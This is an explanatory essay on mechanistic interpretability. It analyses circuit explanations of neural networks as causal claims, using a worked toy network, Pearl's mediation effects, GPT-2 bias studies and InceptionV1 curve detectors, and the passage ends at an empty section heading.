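# Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks as Causal Claims

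## What does a circuit explanation say?

A circuit explanation is an account of how an artificial neural network produces some part of its behaviour. It picks out a few of the network's internal units, usually neurons, and the connections between them. The claim is that activity in the earlier units causes activity in the later ones, which eventually causes the output. For instance, an account of how an image classifier recognises a car might run from neurons that respond to wheels and windows to a neuron that responds to whole cars. Such explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal computation of trained networks as well as their answers. The field exists because engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

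Circuit explanations use causal language. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that saying a circuit computes a function, or that a component mediates a behaviour, makes a claim about causal influence inside the model. The paper adds that researchers use words such as "circuit" and "mechanism" for different quantities in different studies, which makes results hard to compare. Two people can read the same diagram of neurons and arrows as making quite different claims.

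### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds the products together, usually adds a constant as well, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the neuron's output is therefore

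ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

This output is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while activations change from one input to the next. Activity in an earlier neuron pushes a later one up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative. Networks arrange their neurons in layers, each taking the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would reduce to one large weighted sum, and no neuron could stay at zero over one range of inputs and start to respond over another.

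A network of four neurons is enough to show all of this. Let A be the input, let B and C form the middle layer, and let D be the output:

B = ReLU(2A)

C = ReLU(3A − 4)

D = ReLU(1.5B + 2C)

When A = 1, B is 2. The sum inside C is −1, so C is 0 and D is 3. When A = 2, B is 4, C is 2 and D is 10. Doubling A from 1 to 2 more than triples D because C starts to contribute once A passes 4/3. The network computes D = 3A for positive A below 4/3, and D = 9A − 8 above it. Two weight paths (chains of weights from one neuron to a later one) lead from A to D. One runs through B with weights 2 and 1.5, and the other runs through C with weights 3 and 2. Both paths' weights are present for every input, but when A = 1 the path through C contributes nothing to D.

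### The definition of a circuit

The current use of "circuit" goes back to work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit in *Zoom In* as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons or combinations of neurons, and its edges join nodes in adjacent layers and carry the weights between them. One of their three central claims is that "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits", where a feature is, roughly, a unit that tracks some property of the input. They argue that because every neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer followed by a ReLU, a researcher who understands the features in two neighbouring layers should also be able to understand the weights between them. They report that this worked in many cases, for example with curve detectors (neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular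 angle), which take input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative", but held that statements about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In the four-neuron network, a person who understands the role of C will correctly predict that setting the weight from C to D to zero lowers D from 10 to 6 when A = 2 and makes no difference when A = 1.

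Under this definition, any selection of nodes and edges is a circuit. The whole four-neuron network is one, and so are A → B → D and A → C → D. A circuit explanation is therefore informative only because of what its proponents claim about the subgraph they selected.

### Transformers

Most recent circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add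 to it. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's stream separately. It multiplies the stream by one table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the stream. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function produces, so it is the counterpart of B or C in the small network.

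This design changes what an edge is. Every layer adds to a shared sum, so an early layer's output can reach a much later layer without passing through the layers between, and edges need not join adjacent layers. Elhage and colleagues describe these links with "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights (they set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates this somewhat). With attention, how strongly information flows from one token to another also depends on the text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, therefore treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, and allow both nodes and edges to differ from input to input. Barez and colleagues use a still broader definition, in which a node may be an entire attention head or MLP and an edge represents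 a flow of information. Arrows in a modern circuit diagram may therefore represent something other than individual weights.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Circuit explanations usually attach meanings to their nodes. For example, one neuron might stand for wheels and another for a plural subject. A node with such a meaning is called a feature. A feature can be a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the small network, 1.5B + 2C is a direction in the layer formed by B and C, and D takes it as input. Edges between directions work like edges between neurons. If W is the table of weights between two layers, and n₁ and n₂ are lists of coefficients that define a direction in each layer, the edge between those directions has weight n₁Wn₂ᵀ, a single number.

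Directions are needed because many neurons have no single meaning. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite it and found cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, too many to consider one by one.

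One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In an early example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars fairly cleanly, and in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. For example, a layer of two neurons can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a ReLU removes the negative readings, so there is no interference. When two features are active together, both at strength 1, each reads as 0.5 instead. Superposition is therefore useful when features rarely occur at the same time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data and found this pattern.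 Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when features were often active, and stored additional ones, with some interference, when they were rare.

Researchers have not settled how far this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, has since proposed that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated patterns have a meaning that researchers have not yet recognised.

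Practical evidence also suggests that neurons are better units than their reputation implies. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, that make a verb agree in number with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to score almost perfectly on the standard tests, and the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from features that a separate, specially trained network had extracted. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's final output, after the second multiplication, where the individual numbers have no special status, and those circuits were about a hundred times larger. The size of a circuit therefore depends heavily on the choice of units.

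### Four claims in one diagram

Suppose somebody explains the four-neuron network by drawing A → B → D. The drawing can express at least four claims, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that one neuron affects another, such as B affecting D. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) treats a network's computation as a causal graph in which every component is a possible intermediate cause. On that view, testing the claim requires an intervention. An experimenter sets B to another value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and observes D. With A = 2, changing B from 4 to 0 lowers D from 10 to 4, so B affects D on that input. An effect found on one input may be absent on another. For example, setting C to zero lowers D by 4 when A = 2 but doesn't change D when A = 1. The experiment on B also doesn't measure how much C contributes.

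A claim about a path also specifies the route, for example that A affects D through B. Changing A and observing D cannot establish this, because the change may also reach D through C. The experimenter has to let the change reach D through B while holding C at its old value. This experiment would show that B carries the whole effect when A is between 0 and 4/3, and only part of it beyond that range.

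The next claim is that the subgraph is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with zeros or averages to remove the information in them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual criterion, that a circuit is a faithful mechanistic explanation of a task if the model's behaviour on the task's dataset is preserved under ablation. With C fixed at zero, the small network computes D = 3A for every positive A. This matches the full network's output exactly for A up to 4/3, but at A = 2 it gives 6 instead of 10. Whether A → B → D is sufficient therefore depends on the inputs in the dataset, and a claim of sufficiency is incomplete unless it specifies that dataset. This has some practical importance because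 some researchers look for a circuit that works for a whole task, while others look for one that explains the answer to a single prompt.

The strongest claim is that the subgraph is the computation the model actually uses, and that the labels correctly describe what its parts mean. Under the criterion just quoted, evidence of sufficiency is enough to call something a "faithful mechanistic explanation", which seems too lenient. Consider a second network with B′ = ReLU(A) and D′ = ReLU(3B′). Its output equals the original network's on every input up to 4/3, although its middle neuron has half the value of B. Telling the two networks apart on those inputs requires examining or altering the middle neuron, because their outputs are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the extreme case, a causal model with one hidden variable that computes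 the entire answer in a single step. Any network can be written this way, and the resulting model matches every output without explaining anything.

Claims about what a component means need another kind of evidence. If the diagram labels A "brightness" but A also responds to the fronts of cars, the label is wrong, even though every activation and every intervention on B, C and D would come out exactly as before. Finding the error requires studying which inputs activate A. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly distinguishes claims that a component, path or circuit supports a behaviour of the original network from claims that offer a separate, higher-level model of what the network computes. Joshi and colleagues find that circuit studies tend to aim to show that the circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour, but the evidence typically shows only that ablating it in one chosen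 way changed the model's behaviour on the prompts tested.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another, in either direction. *FlyHack* (2026) reports experiments on ten models of the fly's visual system, with 604 connections and wiring constrained by a map of real neurons. The experimenters measured each connection's individual effect, ranked the connections by that effect, and asked how many of the top-ranked ones would reproduce the model's response to motion on at least six of eight video clips. With all other connections set to zero, the median was 320, more than half of the total, so accurate knowledge of individual effects had not led to a small sufficient circuit. They then replaced the other connections with average values taken from the same stimulus. A step-by-step search found sets that passed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of these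 sets contained any route from a light-sensitive cell to the part of the model where the experimenters read the response. The averages had leaked information about the stimulus, so a set could pass without a path for the signal.

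## In what sense does one neuron, or one weight, cause another neuron's activation?

An arrow from B to D in a circuit diagram usually means that B's activation is a cause of D's. Researchers who draw such arrows mostly rely on the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change to X, meaning that it can affect Y only through X. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if being treated makes them feel better, because they may then recover even though the drug does nothing. The account states precisely what a causal claim predicts, but it doesn't reduce causation to something simpler, since "intervention"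 is itself a causal notion.

### The forward pass as a causal model

Pearl represents causal claims with a structural causal model, which is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. Each equation stands for a separate mechanism, which someone could change without changing the others. To intervene on a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

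The forward pass of a neural network, the computation that takes an input to an output, already has this form. In the four-neuron network, setting B to 0 replaces B = ReLU(2A) with B = 0 and leaves the equations for C and D unchanged. When A = 2, this lowers D, as in the earlier experiment, but does not change C. Setting D to 0 does not change A, B or C. So B influences D, but not the reverse, even though a person who observes that D is 10 can work out that B is 4.

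The equations also contain more than the values they produce. Since 1.5B always equals ReLU(3A) and 2C always equals ReLU(6A − 8), one could write

D = ReLU(3A) + ReLU(6A − 8)

and all four neurons would have the same values as before on every input. In the rewritten model, however, setting B to 0 leaves D at 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with a pair of linear systems that agree on every observed correlation and disagree about one intervention. On the interventionist account, the system that gets the intervention right describes the causal facts. For a neural network there is little doubt about which one that is, because the program computes D from B and C, and an experimenter can overwrite B halfway through and see what happens.

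The definition is rather permissive. When A = 1, C is zero, but raising C to 1 increases D from 3 to 5, so C counts as a cause of D even though it contributes nothing on that input. In a large network, many neurons will count as causes of many later ones. A useful claim has to specify the change (from which value to which), the state of everything else, and the size of the effect.

### Total, direct and path-specific effects

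Suppose A changes from 2 to 1. D falls from 10 to 3, so the total effect is −7. The change reaches D through both B and C, and an experimenter can separate the two routes by giving B and C different values of A:

| Value of A given to B | Value of A given to C | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The effect through B is −3 and the effect through C is −4.

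*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the general definitions, which depend on a mediator Z, a variable lying between cause and effect. The natural indirect effect is the change in the output when the input keeps its old value but Z takes the value it would have had under the new one. The natural direct effect is the change when the input takes its new value but Z keeps its old one. With B as the mediator, the indirect effect is 7 − 10 = −3 and the direct effect is 6 − 10 = −4. "Direct" here means "by any route that avoids B". A has no weight connecting it to D, so its direct effect on D is zero if B and C are both mediators.

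A natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would have without treatment, whereas a controlled direct effect holds it at a value the experimenter picks. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect, because it does nothing when the patient's aspirin stays at its untreated level of zero, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin at a positive dose. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they set a neuron either to a number they pick or to the value it takes on another input.

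In the table, the two effects add up to the total because D's weighted sum stays positive, so the ReLU doesn't change it. Suppose we add a bias of −8, so that D = ReLU(1.5B + 2C − 8). Changing A from 2 to 1 now lowers D from 2 to 0, a total effect of −2. The change through B alone also lowers D to 0, as does the change through C alone, so the separate effects sum to −4, twice the total. When A goes from 1 to 2 instead, neither route alone changes D, but both together raise it by 2. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, here −2 − 0. In a linear system, the reverse change has an equal and opposite effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. We can reasonably say that B carries three sevenths of the effect in the original network, but the effect in the altered network can't be divided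 into shares this way.

Holding neurons fixed isn't always enough to isolate a path. If B also fed into C, then measuring the route A → B → C → D would require C to receive B's new value while D received B's old value, which no single value of B can achieve. Pearl instead modifies the inputs to each equation, so that inputs along the chosen path take their new values and all others keep their old ones. The total effect in this modified model is the path-specific effect. Path patching in language models does much the same thing. A path-specific effect can be large even when the total effect in the original model is zero, because the effects along two routes may cancel.

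### Mediation analysis in a language model

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Mueller and colleagues credit this paper with making causal interpretability more popular. In the paper's running example, the model continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The paper defines the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which gives about 92.6. This number is large partly because the old ratio is so small.

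To find the indirect effect through a neuron, the experimenters left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has when the prompt contains "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Medical researchers generally can't run this pair of experiments, because it requires the same patient both with and without the treatment. Pearl explains that ordinary randomised trials therefore don't reveal average natural direct effects without further assumptions, and that some path-specific effects can't be determined even in quite simple causal models. Vig and colleagues point out that with a language model, one can compute the output for the same prompt under any intervention.

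They also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The intervention replaced a head's attention pattern, which is how strongly the head draws on each earlier word. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them at once. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect. Vig and colleagues also found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. The altered four-neuron network shows that such a result isn't guaranteed for other components or behaviours.

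### Is a weight a cause?

In the models so far, activations are the variables and weights are part of the equations. The weight of 1.5 from B to D works like a regression coefficient with a causal interpretation. If an intervention raises B by 1, D rises by 1.5, as long as D's weighted sum stays above zero. On this reading, the weight is a parameter of the law that connects cause and effect, not another cause.

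However, a modeller may also write the weight as a variable w, so that D = ReLU(wB + 2C). When A = 2, changing w from 1.5 to 0 lowers D from 10 to 4, so w passes the interventionist test. Pearl discusses the same choice for a drug that causes headaches. A manufacturer that removes this side effect disables the link from the drug to the headache, but doesn't set anyone's headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons. One could add a variable for that link and set it to zero, but Pearl considers this unnatural and prefers to describe the change as switching off a path.

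Both readings seem acceptable, and they suit different questions. The weights can't explain why D is 10 on one input and 3 on another, because they are the same in both runs, but they are the obvious candidate for explaining why one network shows a bias and another doesn't. Vig and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with a copy whose weights were random. The average total effect on their prompts about professions was 112.28 in the trained model and 0.12 in the random one, and they concluded that training causes the bias. Since this comparison changes all 117 million parameters at once, it doesn't show which ones matter.

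Interventions on activations and on weights also differ in scope. Setting B to 0 affects one run, although an experimenter may repeat it on many inputs. Setting w to 0 changes the network itself, so D becomes 2C on every input, which is 0 for A up to 4/3 and 6A − 8 above that. Both interventions give D = 4 when A = 2, but their effects would differ if B also fed another neuron. That neuron would lose B's signal if B were set to 0 and keep it if w were set to 0.

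*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another function. Setting B to 0 is a hard intervention on B. Editing w is a soft intervention on D, which still depends on C, and also on B if the edit only halves w. Correctly predicting a weight edit's effect on one input is therefore weak evidence about the edited network, which will behave differently on other inputs.

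### One input or many

Whether B's value caused D's value on a particular input is a different question from whether B generally causes D across many inputs, and an average effect can be a poor guide to the effect on a single input. In the earlier example, setting C to zero lowered D by 4 on one input and did not change it on the other, so the average reduction of 2 is wrong for both. Vig and colleagues averaged over 2,873 prompts made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the smallest model, the probability of "he" after "The … said that" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8% depending on the profession. An average effect over such varied prompts may not match the effect on any one of them.

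In a single case, removing a cause may not change the effect. Suppose one gunman kills a victim, while a second holds his fire but would have shot if the first had not. The victim would have died even without the first shot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one strategy for such cases, from a literature that includes Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's work, which is to combine interventions. If we hold the second gunman to what he actually did, then whether the victim dies depends on whether the first one shoots. A neuron with a backup elsewhere in the network needs the same treatment.

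An inactive neuron can also be a cause. When A = 1, D is 3 instead of 5 because C is 0 instead of 1. Interventionists count this as causation, just as they count a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death. Some rival theories count neither case, because they require a physical process that transfers energy or momentum from cause to effect. Researchers who say that an inactive neuron "allowed" an output are therefore relying on the interventionist account.

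### Causes and parts

"Mechanism" has several meanings in this field. In a structural causal model, each equation is a mechanism. Mueller and colleagues note that in the causality literature the word refers to a chain from a cause to an effect. Philosophers of science often follow Machamer, Darden and Craver, for whom a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they give rise to a phenomenon. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies this account to neural networks.

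In such a mechanism, neuron B is both a cause of D and a part of the process by which the network computes D from A. Similarly, a piston's stroke is part of an engine's running, and it would be odd to call it a cause of the running. Carl Craver calls this relation between part and whole constitutive relevance. His test for it is that changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and getting the whole to perform the behaviour should change the part. Ablation tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher has to give the network inputs that elicit the behaviour and check that the neuron responds.

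Confusing the two relations can produce arrows that don't represent causal effects. Suppose a researcher treats the sum B + C as a feature and draws an arrow to it from B. Raising B by 1 with C held fixed raises the feature by 1 by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Intervening on the feature is also ambiguous, because setting B + C to 3 gives D = 4.5 if B = 3 and C = 0, but D = 5.5 if B = 1 and C = 2. Geiger and colleagues handle features that share neurons by translating a layer's activations into new coordinates without losing information. An experimenter can then change one coordinate and hold the others fixed, although the result still depends on which other coordinates the researcher chose.

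The mechanist tradition has shaped how some researchers define their field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not the software product around it. Ontic explanations refer to things that really exist in the network, not convenient rules of thumb. Causal-mechanistic explanations follow the process from cause to effect without gaps, which excludes correlations, general laws and appeals to purpose. An explanation should also match the model's intermediate steps, so the two-step network in the previous section, whose middle neuron had half the value of B, would do badly even where its outputs were perfect. *Mechanistic?* (2024) has a looser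 definition, which requires only that an explanation use causal mechanisms to account for some part of the change from input to output, but it reports that recent work has argued for requiring a complete pathway. If a complete pathway is required, "B affects D" is at most part of an explanation.

### What is left to discover?

Anyone with a copy of a network's weights can compute any of these effects exactly. Geiger and colleagues accept that researchers have the complete causal story of a network at the level of individual weights and operations, but they argue that these facts, stated as long lists of numbers, don't give people an understanding of how the model works. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that one could write a whole language model as a single function and still be unable to explain why it behaved as it did in a particular context.

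This answer is right, but it makes the problem sound more psychological than it is, because being able to compute any effect doesn't tell us which ones to compute. Testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 interventions per prompt. But the heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, and the altered four-neuron network shows that we can't always infer a joint effect from the separate ones. Vig and colleagues therefore had to search for important subsets. One of their methods took the heads with the largest individual effects, and another repeatedly added whichever head contributed most to the group so far. Finding that ten heads matched the effect of all 144 was a discovery, even though every equation involved was already public.

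Which variables to use is also an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the relevant variables are generally not neurons, and that researchers have to posit and discover them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. This may be too strong, since Arora and colleagues found small neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. Causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model accurately summarises a detailed one, offers one way to judge a proposed set of variables, but researchers have to propose the set first.

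*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online post from a project on choosing between rival subcircuits, raises the more technical objection that standard causal graphs fit neural networks poorly because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. Such graphs usually come with a rule, d-separation, for reading off which variables should be statistically independent once the values of others are known. In the four-neuron network, the value of A determines the values of B, C and D, so B and D are independent given A even though B is a direct cause of D. Someone inferring the graph from recorded activations might well leave out the arrow from B to D.

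Most circuit researchers, though, do not need to infer the graph this way. Geiger and colleagues define causal models without probabilities. One variable is a parent of another if changing it alone, with all others fixed, can change the value that the other's equation gives. Setting B to 0 while A and C both stay at 2 changes D, so B is a parent of D. That combination never occurs in an ordinary run, but an experimenter can create it. The objection still applies to methods that estimate influence only from correlations between activations. The post also argues that structural causal models require researchers to choose their variables first, when the meaningful units of a language model may be unknown and spread over many neurons. Removing probability does not solve this problem. The post instead suggests newer frameworks that define causal effects on subspaces without requiring researchers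 to choose variables first.

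## What can be learned from the weights alone?

A network's weights are the same for every input, so an explanation based on them could also hold for every input. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. They also point out that neuroscientists who map the connections between neurons would still have to find out whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. Researchers who study artificial networks can read this information directly from the weights.

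A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The best-known attempt to read a circuit from its weights comes from those early layers.

### Reading a curve detector

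The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and the simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. A curve detector takes its input from a 5×5 patch of positions, so 25 weights connect it to any one early detector. If e(i, j) is the early detector's activation at a position in the patch and w(i, j) is the weight for that position, the early detector adds

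w(1,1)e(1,1) + w(1,2)e(1,2) + … + w(5,5)e(5,5)

to the curve detector's sum. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace out the curve itself, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight is 0.4 at five positions along the curve and −0.1 everywhere else. An early detector that is active at strength 1 at those five positions adds 2. If it is active at one of them and at four positions off the curve, it adds 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The curve detector therefore gets a strong push only where short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

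Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so they inhibit the later neuron. When the orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the match is better. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the curve from one curve detector to the next. This regularity is good evidence that the pattern is not an accident, and because of it, someone who understands one curve detector understands most of the others.

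### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the label "curve detector". Three of them provide causal evidence, because researchers control the image and observe the neuron. One is feature visualisation, which optimises an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. For these neurons it reliably produces curves, and everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. Another uses drawings with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons respond to curves near the expected orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. In the third, rotating a photograph that activates one curve detector gradually turns that detector off, while the detector for the next orientation turns on.

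The evidence from ordinary photographs is correlational. Photographs that strongly activate a curve detector reliably contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves. Photographs of curves also tend to contain wheels and plates, so this evidence would be weak by itself. But it complements feature visualisation, which finds the images that activate a neuron most and may miss a second, unrelated kind that also activates it.

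The other three arguments rest on weights:

- The incoming weights form a recognisable algorithm for detecting curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, although there are many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.
- The outgoing weights lead to neurons for shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
- A person can set all the weights by hand, following this account of the algorithm, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

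Together, the seven arguments strongly support the label, though Olah and colleagues accept that some rare other kind of image might also activate the neurons. The arguments give weaker support to a claim about what the curve detectors do to the rest of the network, because none of them involves changing a curve detector's activation and measuring the effect on the network's answer. That claim depends on inferring effects from outgoing weights.

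### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The hand-written version is the most striking of the seven. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) showed synthetic curves to both the artificial neurons and the natural ones. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

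This shows that the explanation is complete enough for someone to write a working curve detector from it. A vague account could not be used this way, because the person writing the program has to choose every number. The result also shows that the many small weights nobody understands are not necessary for detecting curves about as well as the original network does.

This comparison doesn't show that InceptionV1 detects curves only in this way. Two networks can have the same outputs and different internal steps, as the earlier example with B′ showed. That is less of a concern here than if only the outputs matched, because the researchers took the hand-set pattern from the network's own weights. Still, the comparison used drawings that varied in radius and orientation, so it is limited evidence about photographs, where colour, texture and clutter also vary and the natural neurons' small weights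 may matter. A stronger test would replace the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure how well the whole network still classifies images.

### Editing weights as a test

The weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues proposed varies in difficulty. They note that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. In the four-neuron network, a person can predict what an edit does to D by multiplying, without knowing what the neurons represent. The test is harder when the edit is deep inside a large network and the person must predict the network's behaviour in terms of the labels.

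Olah's talk gives the example of two pathways in InceptionV1, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other and later converge on neurons that respond to both. When the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The explanation predicts this, but removing any important neuron is likely to cause some errors. A better test is to check that the network still classifies animals facing left correctly, as the explanation also predicts.

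*Understanding RL Vision* describes a test with this kind of control built in. The researchers took a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game with various hazards, and edited its weights by hand so that it would ignore certain hazards but otherwise play as before. They then checked which hazards made the edited network fail. A specific failure is much harder to predict by luck than a general drop in performance. Even so, a successful edit mainly supports the claims about the weights that changed, and the researchers' account of the rest of the circuit could still be wrong.

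### A large weight is not a large effect

The four-neuron network shows why one can't simply read effects from weights. The weights on the path from A to D through C multiply to 6, and those on the path through B multiply to 3. On the weights alone, C looks twice as important as B. The actual contributions to D are different:

| A | Contribution through B | Contribution through C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
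| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The path through C has the larger product, but it contributes nothing when A = 1 and contributes more than the path through B only when A exceeds 8/3. The products give rates of change while C is active, so a small increase in A then raises D by six times that amount through C and three times through B.

Individual weights are even less informative, because they depend on the scale of each neuron. If we halve the weight from A to B and double the weight from B to D, B's activation halves and D stays the same on every input. The weight from B to D rises from 1.5 to 3, but B is no more important than before, and the product of the weights along the path is still 3.

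Someone who reads the full equations, including the constant −4 in C, can work all this out without running the network. But the equations don't show which inputs the network will receive. If A never exceeds 4/3 in practice, the path through C has no effect, however large its weights. In a large network, different inputs activate different sets of neurons, and there are far too many possible sets to list, so researchers usually need data to find out which paths matter.

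### Multiplying weights across layers

Researchers often want to know how one neuron affects another that is two or more layers later. A common shortcut is to multiply the weights along each path, add up the products and ignore the nonlinear functions in between. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. The 5×5 weights of the curve detectors are an example, because InceptionV1 passes the early detectors' activations through a narrower layer before they reach the curve detectors. The published diagrams show the expanded weights, which leave out one ReLU.

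Expanded weights can reveal structure that is not visible in the weights of individual layers. Voss and colleagues describe a neuron that takes input from several detectors for the contrast between colour and black-and-white. The weights one layer further back show that these inputs combine to detect an absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

Expanded weights can also be badly wrong. In the four-neuron network, the expanded weight from A to D is 3 + 6 = 9. This is the correct rate of change when A is above 4/3, but three times the correct rate when A is between 0 and 4/3. The error is worse if we change the middle layer to B = ReLU(A) and C = ReLU(−A), and let D = B + C. D then equals the absolute value of A, but the expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, as if A had no influence on D.

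Voss and colleagues found this problem in InceptionV1's boundary detectors, which respond when fine detail gives way to a smoother area, in either direction. Fine detail on a given side excites the detectors for one direction and inhibits those for the other. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so neurons that strongly influence boundary detection appear to have almost no influence.

Small weights are another difficulty. Researchers generally look at the largest weights into a neuron because there are too many small ones to examine. But a thousand inputs with weights of 0.01 can add as much as ten inputs with weights of 1. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter, but suspect that polysemantic neurons make them more important. If two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them creates 25 connections between meanings, and the network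 may need only one of these.

### Virtual weights in transformers

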